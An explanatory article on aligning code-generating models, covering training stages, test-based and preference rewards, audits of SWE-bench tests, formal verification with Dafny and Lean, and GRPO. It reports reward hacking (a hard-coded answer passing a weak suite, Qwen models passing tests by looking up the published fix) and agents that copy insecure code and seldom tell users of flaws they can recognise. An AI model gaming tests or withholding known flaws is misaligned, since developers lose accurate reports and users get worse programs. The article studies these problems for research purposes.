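# Aligning code generation models: tests, execution feedback and developers' preferences

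## How code models are trained and why code differs from conversation

A code model is a language model trained to write or change programs. Early code models completed a line or function that a programmer had begun. Most current ones also work as coding agents, which take a task in ordinary language, read a project's files, run commands and edit the code over many steps. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used such agents daily at work.

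A code model is aligned when it writes the program its user wants and truthfully describes what that program does. Alignment differs from skill because a model that is able to write the right program may still write a worse one. Developers align models mostly through training, so it helps to know what each stage rewards.

### From predicting text to maximising a score

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model reads an enormous body of text and code and, at each position, predicts the next token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol). The model is then adjusted to make the actual next token more probable. Many code models also practise reconstructing the middle of a function from its beginning and end. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) notes that this suits programmers working in the middle of a file. Pretraining rewards likely code even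 when that code is bad. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and Cai, 2026) reviews 114 papers and lists flawed training data as one cause of flawed output, alongside model design, later training and the prompt.

Makers of frontier coding models now add a stage called midtraining, in which the model continues learning to predict text, but on material closer to the work it will do. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's recipe. About 41% of the mixture is pull requests (proposed changes to a project and the discussion around them), 20% is whole repositories and 10% is recorded agent sessions. Most of the rest is replayed pretraining data. Midtraining raised one NVIDIA model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects, from 60.7% to 64.5% after identical fine-tuning.

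The next stage is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public Python code. With one try at each problem, Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short hand-written programming tasks. After fine-tuning on correct standalone functions, it solved 37.7%. But imitation doesn't teach the model which of its own answers were bad, because it only shows the model good ones.

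The last stage, reinforcement learning, fills that gap by using the model's own answers. The model writes several answers, each gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. This stage was long optional for code models. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* tabulates the training of 23 models, all of which had supervised fine-tuning and six of which had reinforcement learning.

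The score can come from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), judges see two answers to one request and mark the better one, which yields a preference pair. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such pairs to give every answer A a number r(A), fitted so that

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The code model then trains to earn a high r, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. For each pair, with A preferred to B, it minimises

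−log σ( β [ log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B)) ] ),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage, and β sets how tightly training holds the model to that copy. In effect, DPO pushes the preferred answer up relative to the rejected one. It is simpler to run, but in its basic form it learns only from the pairs already collected, whereas a reward model can score fresh answers. Either way, whatever the judges got wrong goes into the model.

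The score can also come from an automatic check, which for code is usually a test suite, a set of inputs and expected behaviours. The score is usually 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. This is called an execution-based reward. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical training task as having a description of the work, an environment in which the project runs, and two groups of tests, those that fail on the original code and must pass after the change, and those that already pass and must keep passing.

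In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 50 papers and found that researchers also reward similarity to a reference answer, mainly when the code can't run, as with a half-finished line. When the code can run, similarity is a poor substitute for running it. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones on BLEU, a standard measure of textual overlap.

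### What changes when the answer is a program

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the "second largest" number in a list. The model answers with `sorted(xs)[-2]`, which sorts the list from smallest to largest and takes the second item from the end. This looks right, and it returns 2 for [1,2,3]. For [5,5,3], it returns 5 because the sorted list is [3,5,5], but a user who meant the second largest distinct value wants 3.

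| Program | Runs? | Result on [1,2,3] | Result on [5,5,3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sorted(xs)[-2` | No, a bracket is missing | none | none |
| `sorted(xs)[2]` | Yes | 3 | 5 |
| `sorted(xs)[-2]` | Yes | 2 | 5 |
| `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` | Yes | 2 | 3 |

Generated code can be judged on whether it runs, whether it passes the tests, and whether it does what the user meant. The first program fails at once. The second runs, but a single test on [1,2,3] catches its error. The third passes that test, but whether it is correct depends on whether repeated values count separately, which the user never said. Someone looking for the second-highest bid at an auction may well want 5 when two people bid 5. For that user the fourth program is wrong, and a test that requires 3 would reject a correct answer. Rejecting a correct program is called a false negative, and accepting an incorrect one is a false positive.

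When Chen and colleagues built training problems, some of their prompts described the function so loosely that a valid solution could fail the tests. They sampled 100 answers per problem and discarded every problem on which none passed, judging it either ambiguous or too hard. This filter would still keep the "second largest" problem, whichever reading the tests enforced, as long as at least one of the 100 answers matched that reading.

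Still, being able to run the answer is a large advantage over conversation, as the Codex work shows. The team generated 200 programs for each problem and used tests to grade them. It also trained a related model to write descriptions of code. No automatic check existed for descriptions, so people graded them by hand, and because this was slow they graded only 10 per problem, 1,640 in all. For a code model, half of alignment is describing its own programs truthfully, and running the programs does not measure this.

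Small mistakes also do far more damage in code than in prose. A reader can skip over a typo in a chat answer, but in the table, one missing bracket stops the program, and one missing minus sign makes it return the largest item in a list of three instead of the second largest. How often a mistake stops a program depends partly on the programming language. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that models produced more syntax errors in Go, whose strict rules kept many logically correct programs from compiling. The compiler reports those errors, but the missing minus sign raises no error on a list of three, so nobody notices it without checking the output.

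Spotting a silent error takes someone who can read the code and think of trying a list with a tie. This makes human judgements of code expensive and casual ones unreliable. The error may also stay hidden for a long time. A school could run `sorted(xs)[-2]` on exam marks for months before two pupils tie for first place. Security flaws can be even harder to notice, since ordinary use may never trigger them, and Sun and colleagues point out that they persist even in widely used and heavily scrutinised projects. Someone who rates an answer minutes after reading it cannot take these later failures into account.

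### The Codex result of 2021 and what followed

The gap between what a code model can write and what it does write has been documented since OpenAI's original 2021 Codex model (the paper's page now notes that OpenAI reused the name for a coding agent in May 2025). *Evaluating large language models trained on code* (Chen et al., 2021) proposed a test for misalignment that needs no theory of what a model wants. Under this test, a model is misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it can produce A and can distinguish situations where users want A from those where they want B. A model that cannot produce A is incompetent rather than misaligned.

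The experiment used 158 HumanEval problems. For 30 of them, the researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one count. Code with this kind of bug often runs without error but gives a wrong answer. They then put three solved examples before each new problem, either all correct or all buggy, and compared the results with those from prompts without examples. In some runs, they added an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs.

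Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones. Instructing it to write correct code helped a little but did not close the gap. The gap grew with model size, which suggests that scale alone would make the problem worse. The proposed explanation was the training objective, since a model trained to continue text in the likeliest way will continue buggy code with more buggy code.

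This may not be misalignment, because the strange input may merely have confused the model and left it unable to write good code. Chen and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter much, since GitHub is full of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bugs. However, they assumed without showing it that the model could easily learn to recognise the instruction to write correct code, and their second condition depends on this assumption.

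A commenter on Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter raised a different objection, that a model built to find the most probable continuation was behaving exactly as intended. Shah replied that what matters is whether the model solves the user's problem, whatever its training objective was. Shah's position seems stronger, because the commenter explains why the behaviour arises, but the user still gets a worse program than the model could have written.

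Later work found a more pronounced version of the same pattern in other models. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) put the potential bug inside the function the model had to finish. On problems adapted from HumanEval, this reduced first-try success from 41.1–54.9% to 0.5–3.1%. The same models solved 3.9–9.3% with no partial code at all, so the flawed start was worse than none. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave seven models real Java code that ended just before a line with a known historical bug. The models produced the corrected line about as often as the buggy one, and 44% of their bugs matched the historical bug exactly. This evidence is weaker because the researchers compared text without running the code, and because a model may have memorised the old bug from its training data instead of picking it up from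 the surrounding code.

The best current evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who tested five frontier agents in November 2026. Each agent had to fill in a missing piece of a real C or C++ project. In otherwise identical tasks, similar code elsewhere in the project either contained the relevant safety check or lacked it. The share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. With a general reminder to follow good security practice, that agent's share rose to 100% when the similar code was secure, but only to 68% when it was insecure.

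The researchers then asked three of the agents to review their own flawed solutions, and the agents named the specific flaw in about 70% of cases. Yet the five agents had rarely warned the user in their original closing messages. The highest rate was 11.8%, and three agents never did. These results provide evidence for much of what the Codex paper had to assume, since the agents could write the secure version and could usually recognise the insecure one when asked. The agents also failed at the second half of alignment, which is telling the user truthfully what the program does.

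The C and C++ set has only 20 pairs of tasks from five projects, so its results are tentative. In a separate experiment on web applications, where the neighbouring code was unrelated to the task, insecure neighbours lowered the score by only 3.4 points compared with no neighbours. An agent that follows a project's conventions is usually doing what its user wants, unlike Codex when it copied bugs from unrelated examples. So the cause may have shifted since 2021 from prediction alone towards a habit of consistency that later training preserved or even encouraged. The study does not separate these two causes, but it does show that the training stages added since Codex have not removed the problem.

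### Three demands on a training signal

Chen and colleagues suggested several remedies, among them cleaner training data and RLHF with human judges who have testing and verification tools. All of these need some way to tell good code from bad. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) lists three requirements for such a signal. It should be practical to produce at the scale of training, faithful to what the user really wants rather than to a narrow stand-in, and robust enough to stay accurate when a model is training hard to score well on it.

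The team's view is that most existing methods manage two of the three:

- Tests are cheap and fairly robust, but they cover a thin layer of what the user wants. A suite containing only [1,2,3] cannot tell the two readings of "second largest" apart.
- A model judge, meaning a language model that assesses another model's output, is cheap and can weigh the whole request, including the question of ties. But a model in training can learn what impresses it.
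- Human experts are faithful and hard to fool, and there are nowhere near enough of them.

This is a rule of thumb, and each property comes in degrees. Calling tests "fairly robust" is generous, because the same team caught its own models passing them by looking up the published fix. Experts are faithful only to what they know of the user's wishes, and the team observes that people often cannot state those wishes in full until a counterexample shows what they left out. The user who asked for the second largest number, for example, may never have thought about ties until the program returned 5.

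Robustness is the easiest demand to overlook, because a signal can seem fine until training begins. The suite with the single test [1,2,3], for example, is a thin but useful check on an honest programmer's work. But when it is used as a training score, `return 2` gets full marks even though it ignores the list, and training will encourage a model that happens to produce this answer to repeat it. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. The Qwen Team regards it as an inevitable result of sustained training against an imperfect measure, and concludes that no fixed reward stays useful as models improve, so developers have to keep rebuilding their checks.

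## What tests and proofs can show about a program

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test of the "second largest" function might call it on [1,2,3] and require 2. Programmers call each such comparison an assertion, and a program passes a test suite only if every assertion holds. Tests give evidence about the inputs somebody thought of. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, but it shows only that the program matches its specification (a precise statement of what the program must do), which may itself be wrong.

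### From a merged change to a pass/fail check

Writing tests by hand for every training task would take too long, so developers mostly reuse tests that programmers have already written. On GitHub, users of an open-source project report a problem as an "issue", and a programmer may respond with a pull request that contains both a repair and new tests for it. *The Verification Horizon* describes how Qwen's SWE-Universe pipeline turns such a change into a task:

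1. It splits the merged change into a fix patch, which edits the program, and a test patch, which edits the tests.
2. It restores the project to its state before the fix, inside a container with the right software installed.
3. It creates a script that runs the tests and returns pass or fail.
4. It applies the test patch alone and runs the script, which must fail. It then applies the fix patch as well, and the script must pass.

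If either run gives the wrong result, an agent repairs the script and repeats the check. A coding agent that later attempts the task gets the description and the old code.

The failing run shows that the tests detect the bug, and the passing run shows that at least one solution exists. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that the two runs don't show that every correct fix would pass, or that only correct fixes would.

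Suppose the old code was `sorted(xs)[2]`, which returns 3 for [1,2,3], and the merged fix was `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`. A suite whose only test is [1,2,3] fails on the old code and passes on the new, so the pipeline would keep it. But `sorted(xs)[-2]` also passes, though it gives the wrong answer when the largest value is repeated. Now suppose the programmer had put the code that removes duplicates in a helper function called `distinct`, and the tests call `distinct` directly. The pipeline would keep this suite too, although the suite would reject every solution without a function of that name.

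### Why weak tests do most damage on hard tasks

The harm from false positives depends on how often the model writes correct programs. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones. If 100 of 1,000 attempts are correct, the tests accept those 100 and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so 45 of the 145 accepted programs, or 31%, are wrong. If 500 attempts are correct, the tests accept those 500 and 25 wrong ones, so under 5% of the accepted programs are wrong.

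In general, if a share p of the attempts is correct, and the tests accept a share t of the correct programs and a share f of the wrong ones, then

share of accepted programs that are wrong = f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + tp).

The table keeps f at 5% and varies the other two numbers.

| Correct attempts out of 1,000 | Share of correct programs accepted | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Wrong share of accepted programs |
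|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 500 | 25 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 100% | 100 | 45 | 31% |
| 10 | 100% | 10 | about 50 | 83% |
| 100 | 50% | 50 | 45 | 47% |

Weak tests therefore do the most damage on hard tasks, where few attempts are correct. This is a problem for training, because a model has little left to learn from tasks it already solves. The bottom row shows that false negatives make this worse. When tests reject half of the correct programs, wrong programs make up a larger share of those that pass.

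The calculation treats f as fixed, but it differs from task to task. Zhang and colleagues grouped tasks by how many of a model's eight attempts passed, and found that in each group 19–36% of the passing patches were wrong. This doesn't contradict the calculation, because a high pass rate can come from loose tests as well as from a good model. If all eight attempts pass and two are wrong, for example, the tests caught neither of the wrong ones.

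### What audits of SWE-bench found

Researchers have measured these errors for several years. In 2023, the EvalPlus project increased the number of tests about 80-fold in HumanEval, the set of short tasks on which OpenAI had tested Codex. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) credit EvalPlus with showing that the tests in established benchmarks were insufficient. But HumanEval's tasks each require a single function, and agents now work on whole projects.

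The best-known benchmark for that work is SWE-bench, also from 2023, which takes its tasks from issues and merged changes in 12 Python projects. Some of its tests rejected correct fixes, and some task descriptions were too vague to act on. OpenAI therefore had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks, and in 2024 it released 500 that passed the review as SWE-bench Verified.

Wrong patches still passed the original tests. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests and ran them on both the human fix and the agents' patches. Two of the researchers then reviewed the cases where a patch behaved differently from the fix. One task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data in its inputs x and y. The original test removed values from both inputs at once, and one submitted patch passed it but failed with an error when only x was missing data.

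The UTBoost team found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks. It also found that the benchmark's software misread test logs, for instance when a test's name and its result fell on separate lines. Correcting both problems exposed 169 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as solutions and changed 24.4% of the rankings on the Verified leaderboard.

The SWE-ABS team searched harder and found far more. Its system first writes tests for code that the fix affects and that no existing test runs. It then writes plausible but wrong patches that pass the tests, and adds tests to catch them. In one task from the web framework Django, the program had to convert a password to text before passing it on. The existing test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion had passed.

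The system strengthened the tests for 50.2% of the tasks. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed the old ones (2,184 of 11,041), and the top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises an earlier study of three systems that put the share of wrong patches at 7.8%. The estimates rise as more effort goes into finding wrong patches, so the lower ones are probably best read as minimums.

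However, stronger tests can be unfair. Before its main evaluation, the SWE-ABS team found that new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were tied to particular behaviour of the human fix, and it revised or removed them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) warns against reading 53 out of 500 as the share of correct patches that the new tests rejected, because it counts tasks, not patches. The 19.78% figure still depends on the remaining new tests being fair.

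For false negatives, the main evidence comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests insisted on details of how the programmer had written the fix. In one, they imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions, so many valid solutions failed immediately.
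- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One merged change had repaired three separate problems, and the tests covered all three, but the description covered only one.
- The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for its model, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the 500 were defective even after the expert review of 2024.

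When a test rejects most correct fixes, a model may pass it simply because it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning referred to Django adding such a parameter around version 4.1. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for at least some tasks.

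OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. A researcher working with investigating agents judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. This suggests that agents notice tests that make unfair demands more easily than tests that leave out necessary checks.

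### Whether the tests match the instructions

A defective task distorts the score in a benchmark and can teach the model something wrong in training. *The Verification Horizon* divides the faithfulness of a test-based reward into two parts: whether the instructions are clear enough to act on, and whether the tests check what the instructions require.

The Qwen Team found failures of both kinds. The entire instruction for one task was "do-while loop", but the tests also required an operator unrelated to loops. Another instruction referred the reader to comments in a private Slack channel. A third asked for a fix to a package that failed to load without an optional component, but the tests checked calculations in plasma physics. In a fourth task, the tests required a misspelled word in an output message, so a program that spelled it correctly failed.

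To find such tasks automatically, the team built a model judge that explores the project, runs commands and reads the tests before giving a verdict, and compared its verdicts with human labels. The most fully informed version was given worked examples and the original fix, and its verdict was the majority of three votes. Humans had also labelled clear every task that this version labelled clear, and it identified 83% of the clear tasks. It was less reliable at judging whether tests matched instructions. It identified 87% of the well-matched tasks, but only 76% of the tasks it labelled well matched were correct by the human labels. Filtering with this judge would reduce the number of bad tasks but not remove them all.

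Training on the smaller, filtered set of tasks still raised an internal Qwen model's scores on SWE-bench Pro and on a multilingual version of SWE-bench, while its scores on SWE-bench Verified stayed about the same. The team also noticed that tasks a model never solved were much more often low quality, so a task that looks hard may just be broken.

Zhang and colleagues measured this in November 2026 on SWE-Gym, a public collection of training tasks. They had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol examine each assertion in the tests that a fix must turn from fail to pass. When either model suspected an assertion was unfair, agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the original fix in the disputed detail. The researchers counted the suspicion only if the tests rejected a reasonable alternative.

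By this standard, 55% of the 2,001 tasks judged had tests that reject a correct fix. In a sample used for training, the share was 74% among tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved and 20% among those it sometimes solved. The 55% may be somewhat high, because when two of the researchers checked 45 of the disputed assertions without knowing the verdicts, they agreed in only 33 cases that neither the issue nor the project settled the detail. The difference between unsolved and sometimes-solved tasks is better supported, since it also appears in labels by another team's human annotators.

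Dropping every task that the model never solves removes the less harmful ones. The kind of reinforcement learning used here compares attempts at the same task, so a task on which every attempt fails teaches the model almost nothing. Tasks on which some attempts pass for a bad reason do more harm. For example, one issue asked for a warning about an outdated feature without suggesting any wording, but the tests required the project's exact sentence. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. The two that passed had reproduced the project's sentence, and four others failed only because their wording differed. Training then favours matching a sentence that the model was never shown.

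Zhang and colleagues tested the remedies by training the model on sets of 512 tasks. Training on the audited set, which matched the original set in difficulty, led to scores 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than training on the original set. Dropping the never-solved tasks from the original set did not produce a similar gain. The differences are modest and come from only three training runs per set, and the results of individual runs overlapped somewhat on each benchmark. But averaged over the two benchmarks, every run on the audited tasks gained more than every run on the original ones.

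About a quarter of the patches that passed the tests on the audited tasks were wrong. Adding tests that caught a quarter of these false positives had no detectable effect on benchmark scores. But some wrong patches also pass the benchmarks' tests, so a model that had learned to write fewer of them might not have scored higher.

### Proving a program correct

Adding tests lets fewer incorrect programs pass, but no test suite can cover every list of numbers. Formal verification can cover them all by proving that a program meets a specification. The specification has a precondition, which describes the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which describes how the output must relate to the input.

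Here is a full specification of "second largest" for the user who wants distinct values, written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker:

```
method SecondLargest(xs: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires exists a, b :: a in xs && b in xs && a != b
  ensures r in xs
  ensures |(set v | v in xs && v > r)| == 1
```

The `requires` line is the precondition that the list contains at least two different values, since a list such as [5,5] has no second largest distinct value. The `ensures` lines are the postcondition that the result is in the list and that exactly one distinct value in the list is greater than it. For [5,5,3], 3 satisfies the postcondition because only the value 5 is greater, and 5 does not because no value in the list is greater than 5.

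The Python program `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` meets this specification for a list of any length. Converting the list to a set removes repeats, so after sorting, each value is larger than the one before it. The precondition guarantees at least two distinct values, so the sorted list has a second-to-last item. That item came from the original list, and only the last item is larger.

A computer can check such arguments in two main ways. Dafny and Verus (which is for Rust programs) turn the program and its specification into logical formulas and pass them to an automatic solver. When the solver can't complete a proof, the programmer adds hints, such as a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop. In Lean, the programmer builds the proof explicitly and a small core program checks every step. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) argues that Lean suits language models because it shows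 where a proof failed, whereas automatic solvers are hard to debug.

Models have become much better at writing these proofs. VERINA is a set of 189 Lean tasks from May 2025. The best general-purpose model at the time, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of them in a single try but found a proof for only 4.9%. A few months later, *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave models thousands of formal specifications and asked for both a program and a proof. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

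*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) reports that by October 2026 EasyProver had proved or disproved the required statement in all 189 VERINA tasks. That same month, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) proofs for all 1,007 problems in VeriContest, a benchmark of competitive-programming problems in Rust. They translated each program and its specification into Lean, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved the resulting 1,325 theorems in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 per theorem.

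In VeriContest's own tests earlier in the year, the best model proved only 13.95% of the problems. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the earlier test used Verus and checked a single answer per problem, while Opus could submit each proof up to 40 times. However, 71% of Opus's proofs passed at the first official check.

These problems are mostly short and self-contained, and proof is harder elsewhere. On another set of tasks, EasyProver proved 84.1% of specifications about edge cases but only 31.0% of explicit contracts.

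### When the specification is wrong

VeriContest supplied the specification for all of those proofs. Writing a specification from an ordinary description is a separate skill. In VeriContest's own tests, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program for 92.18% of the problems but an acceptable specification for 48.31%.

Suppose a model wrote this weaker postcondition for the "second largest" function:

```
  ensures r in xs
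  ensures exists v :: v in xs && v > r
```

This specification requires the result to be in the list and below the maximum. The second largest value meets both conditions, but so does the smallest whenever the list has at least two distinct values. Dafny could therefore accept a program that returns `min(xs)`, with a complete and valid proof, even though the program is wrong on every list with three or more distinct values. `sorted(xs)[-2]` is wrong only when the maximum is repeated, but it fails the specification because it returns 5 for `[5,5,3]`.

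A program may also pass verification with almost no specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an existing method for generating verified programs, using Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. For those programs, Dafny had proved basic facts, such as that the program finishes, but nothing about whether its answer was right. The method wasn't designed to prove more, since its prompt supplied expected results for Dafny to check when the program ran, so the 99.1% shouldn't be reported as a measure of correctness.

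Vempaty and colleagues then used their own system, which accepts a proof only if its postcondition refers to a separately written specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.48% and 14.82% of the verified programs still failed held-out tests, which the model could not see. Faulty tests or tools could explain some of these failures, but the likely cause is a specification that misses part of the requirement.

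Specifications can also omit whole aspects of what a user needs. *AxDafny* (2026) describes an agent that verified solutions to 52 of 100 contest problems of medium difficulty. When the researchers converted the 52 programs to Python and ran the contest's own tests, only six passed, while 44 ran out of time and two ran out of memory. The conversion may explain some of the slowness, but the proofs could not rule it out because they covered only the programs' answers, not their running time.

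Human experts also make mistakes when they write specifications. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 problems adapted from HumanEval, each with a human-written reference specification in Lean. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited the benchmark with three coding agents and found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 specifications. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all the findings.

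In 21 of the 80, the author had misread the description. In 48, the author had expressed the requirement incorrectly in Lean, and the most common mistake was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". In the running example, this mistake would require the list to have two different values *and* the result to be the second largest, when the result only needs to be right *if* the list has two different values. No program could satisfy the mistaken requirement on [5,5], because a program can't change what the list contains.

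Proving programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed specifications. For most of the others, the agents proved that some program met the flawed specification. A successful proof is therefore weak evidence that the specification is right.

For another 13 problems, the reference was sound but the description allowed more than one reading, as with ties in the "second largest" example. CLEVER accepts a model's specification only if the model can prove it equivalent to the reference, so it rejects a reasonable specification that settles the ambiguity differently. Under CLEVER's rules, the best agent completed the whole process from description to proved program on 59 of the 161 problems. In CLEVER's original evaluation, with older models and a ten-minute limit, the figure was one. When Sosso and colleagues also accepted specifications based on defensible alternative readings, the best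 agent succeeded on 96.2% of the 157 problems that were possible to solve. The agents judged which readings were defensible, though the researchers inspected the best agent's judgements.

Testing a specification can show that it is too weak. VERINA and VeriContest both include right answers that a good specification must accept and wrong answers that it must reject. For the "second largest" function, one wrong answer is 1 for the list [1,2,3]. The full specification rejects it but the weak one accepts it, which reveals the problem before anyone attempts a proof. As with testing a program, somebody has to think of the revealing case. Testing the specification also can't settle what the user meant, such as whether 5 is a wrong answer for [5,5,3].

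### What Rice's theorem rules out

Checking programs has a mathematical limit, even with a perfect specification. Under Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is semantic if it concerns what the program computes rather than how its text is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Returns the second largest distinct value" is such a property.

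The proof shows that a perfect checker would solve a problem already known to be unsolvable. For any program P and input w, we can build a new program that runs P on w, throws away the result, and then returns `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`. The new program is correct if P stops on w, but incorrect if P runs forever, because then it never returns anything. A perfect checker could therefore be used to determine whether P stops on w. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program and input.

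The theorem still allows proofs that a particular program is correct, as with `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` above. It doesn't apply when the inputs are limited and every program must finish within a fixed time, because a computer could then try every input. For example, there are only 1,110 lists of one to three digits. A checker can also avoid the limit by returning "don't know" for some programs, as Dafny in effect does when its solver stops without an answer.

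*The Verification Horizon* cites the theorem as independent support for its view that a perfect verifier is unrealistic. The theorem gives only narrow support, because training doesn't require a verdict on every possible program. Developers can ask the model for a proof along with its program and reward it only if the proof passes. Checking a finished proof is a mechanical task that always ends, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule it out. This approach produces more false negatives, since a correct program gets no reward if the model can't prove it correct.

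## Training a model on the results of running its code

Once developers have a test suite, they can use it to train a code model on programs that the model writes itself.

### One round of training

For a single task, such as the "second largest" function, a round of reinforcement learning has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at the task, often 8 or 16. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
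2. A sandbox, which is an isolated environment where faulty code can do no harm, runs each attempt against the test suite.
3. Each attempt gets a score, usually 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.
4. The training algorithm makes the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less probable.

The next round uses other tasks and the updated model, so the model keeps learning from its current mistakes.

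A common algorithm for the fourth step is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to DeepSeek's work on mathematical reasoning. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model to predict how well an attempt will score, and compares the real score with the prediction. GRPO needs no second model because it compares each attempt with the rest of its group. If r₁ to r_G are the scores of the G attempts, the advantage of attempt i is

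Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failing attempt gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) points out that these values depend slightly on how the standard deviation is calculated. Dividing by 7 instead of 8 in that calculation gives +1.62 and −0.54.

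| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage A. Training then adjusts the model to increase

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a token in a passing attempt gains nothing more once it has become 20% more probable, which stops one lucky attempt from changing the model too much. Many versions also include the same drift penalty as RLHF.

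The formula uses only the scores, so it treats a false positive like any other pass. Suppose the user wants the second-largest distinct value but the suite contains only [1,2,3], and the two passing attempts are `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` and `sorted(xs)[-2]`. Both get +1.73. If the suite also contained [5,5,3], the first would get +2.65 and the second −0.38. The weak suite therefore boosts the wrong program and reduces the boost for the right one. A lone pass gets the largest boost in the table, and lone passes mostly come from hard tasks, where a pass is most likely to be false.

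When all attempts pass or all fail, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

### CodeRL and RLTF

Researchers trained models on test results before GRPO existed. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gave a program a reward of −1 if it didn't compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it failed a test and +1 if it passed them all. It also trained a critic, a second model that read the program and predicted which of these four outcomes it would have. The critic's internal estimates gave the code model feedback on individual tokens instead of one number for the whole program.

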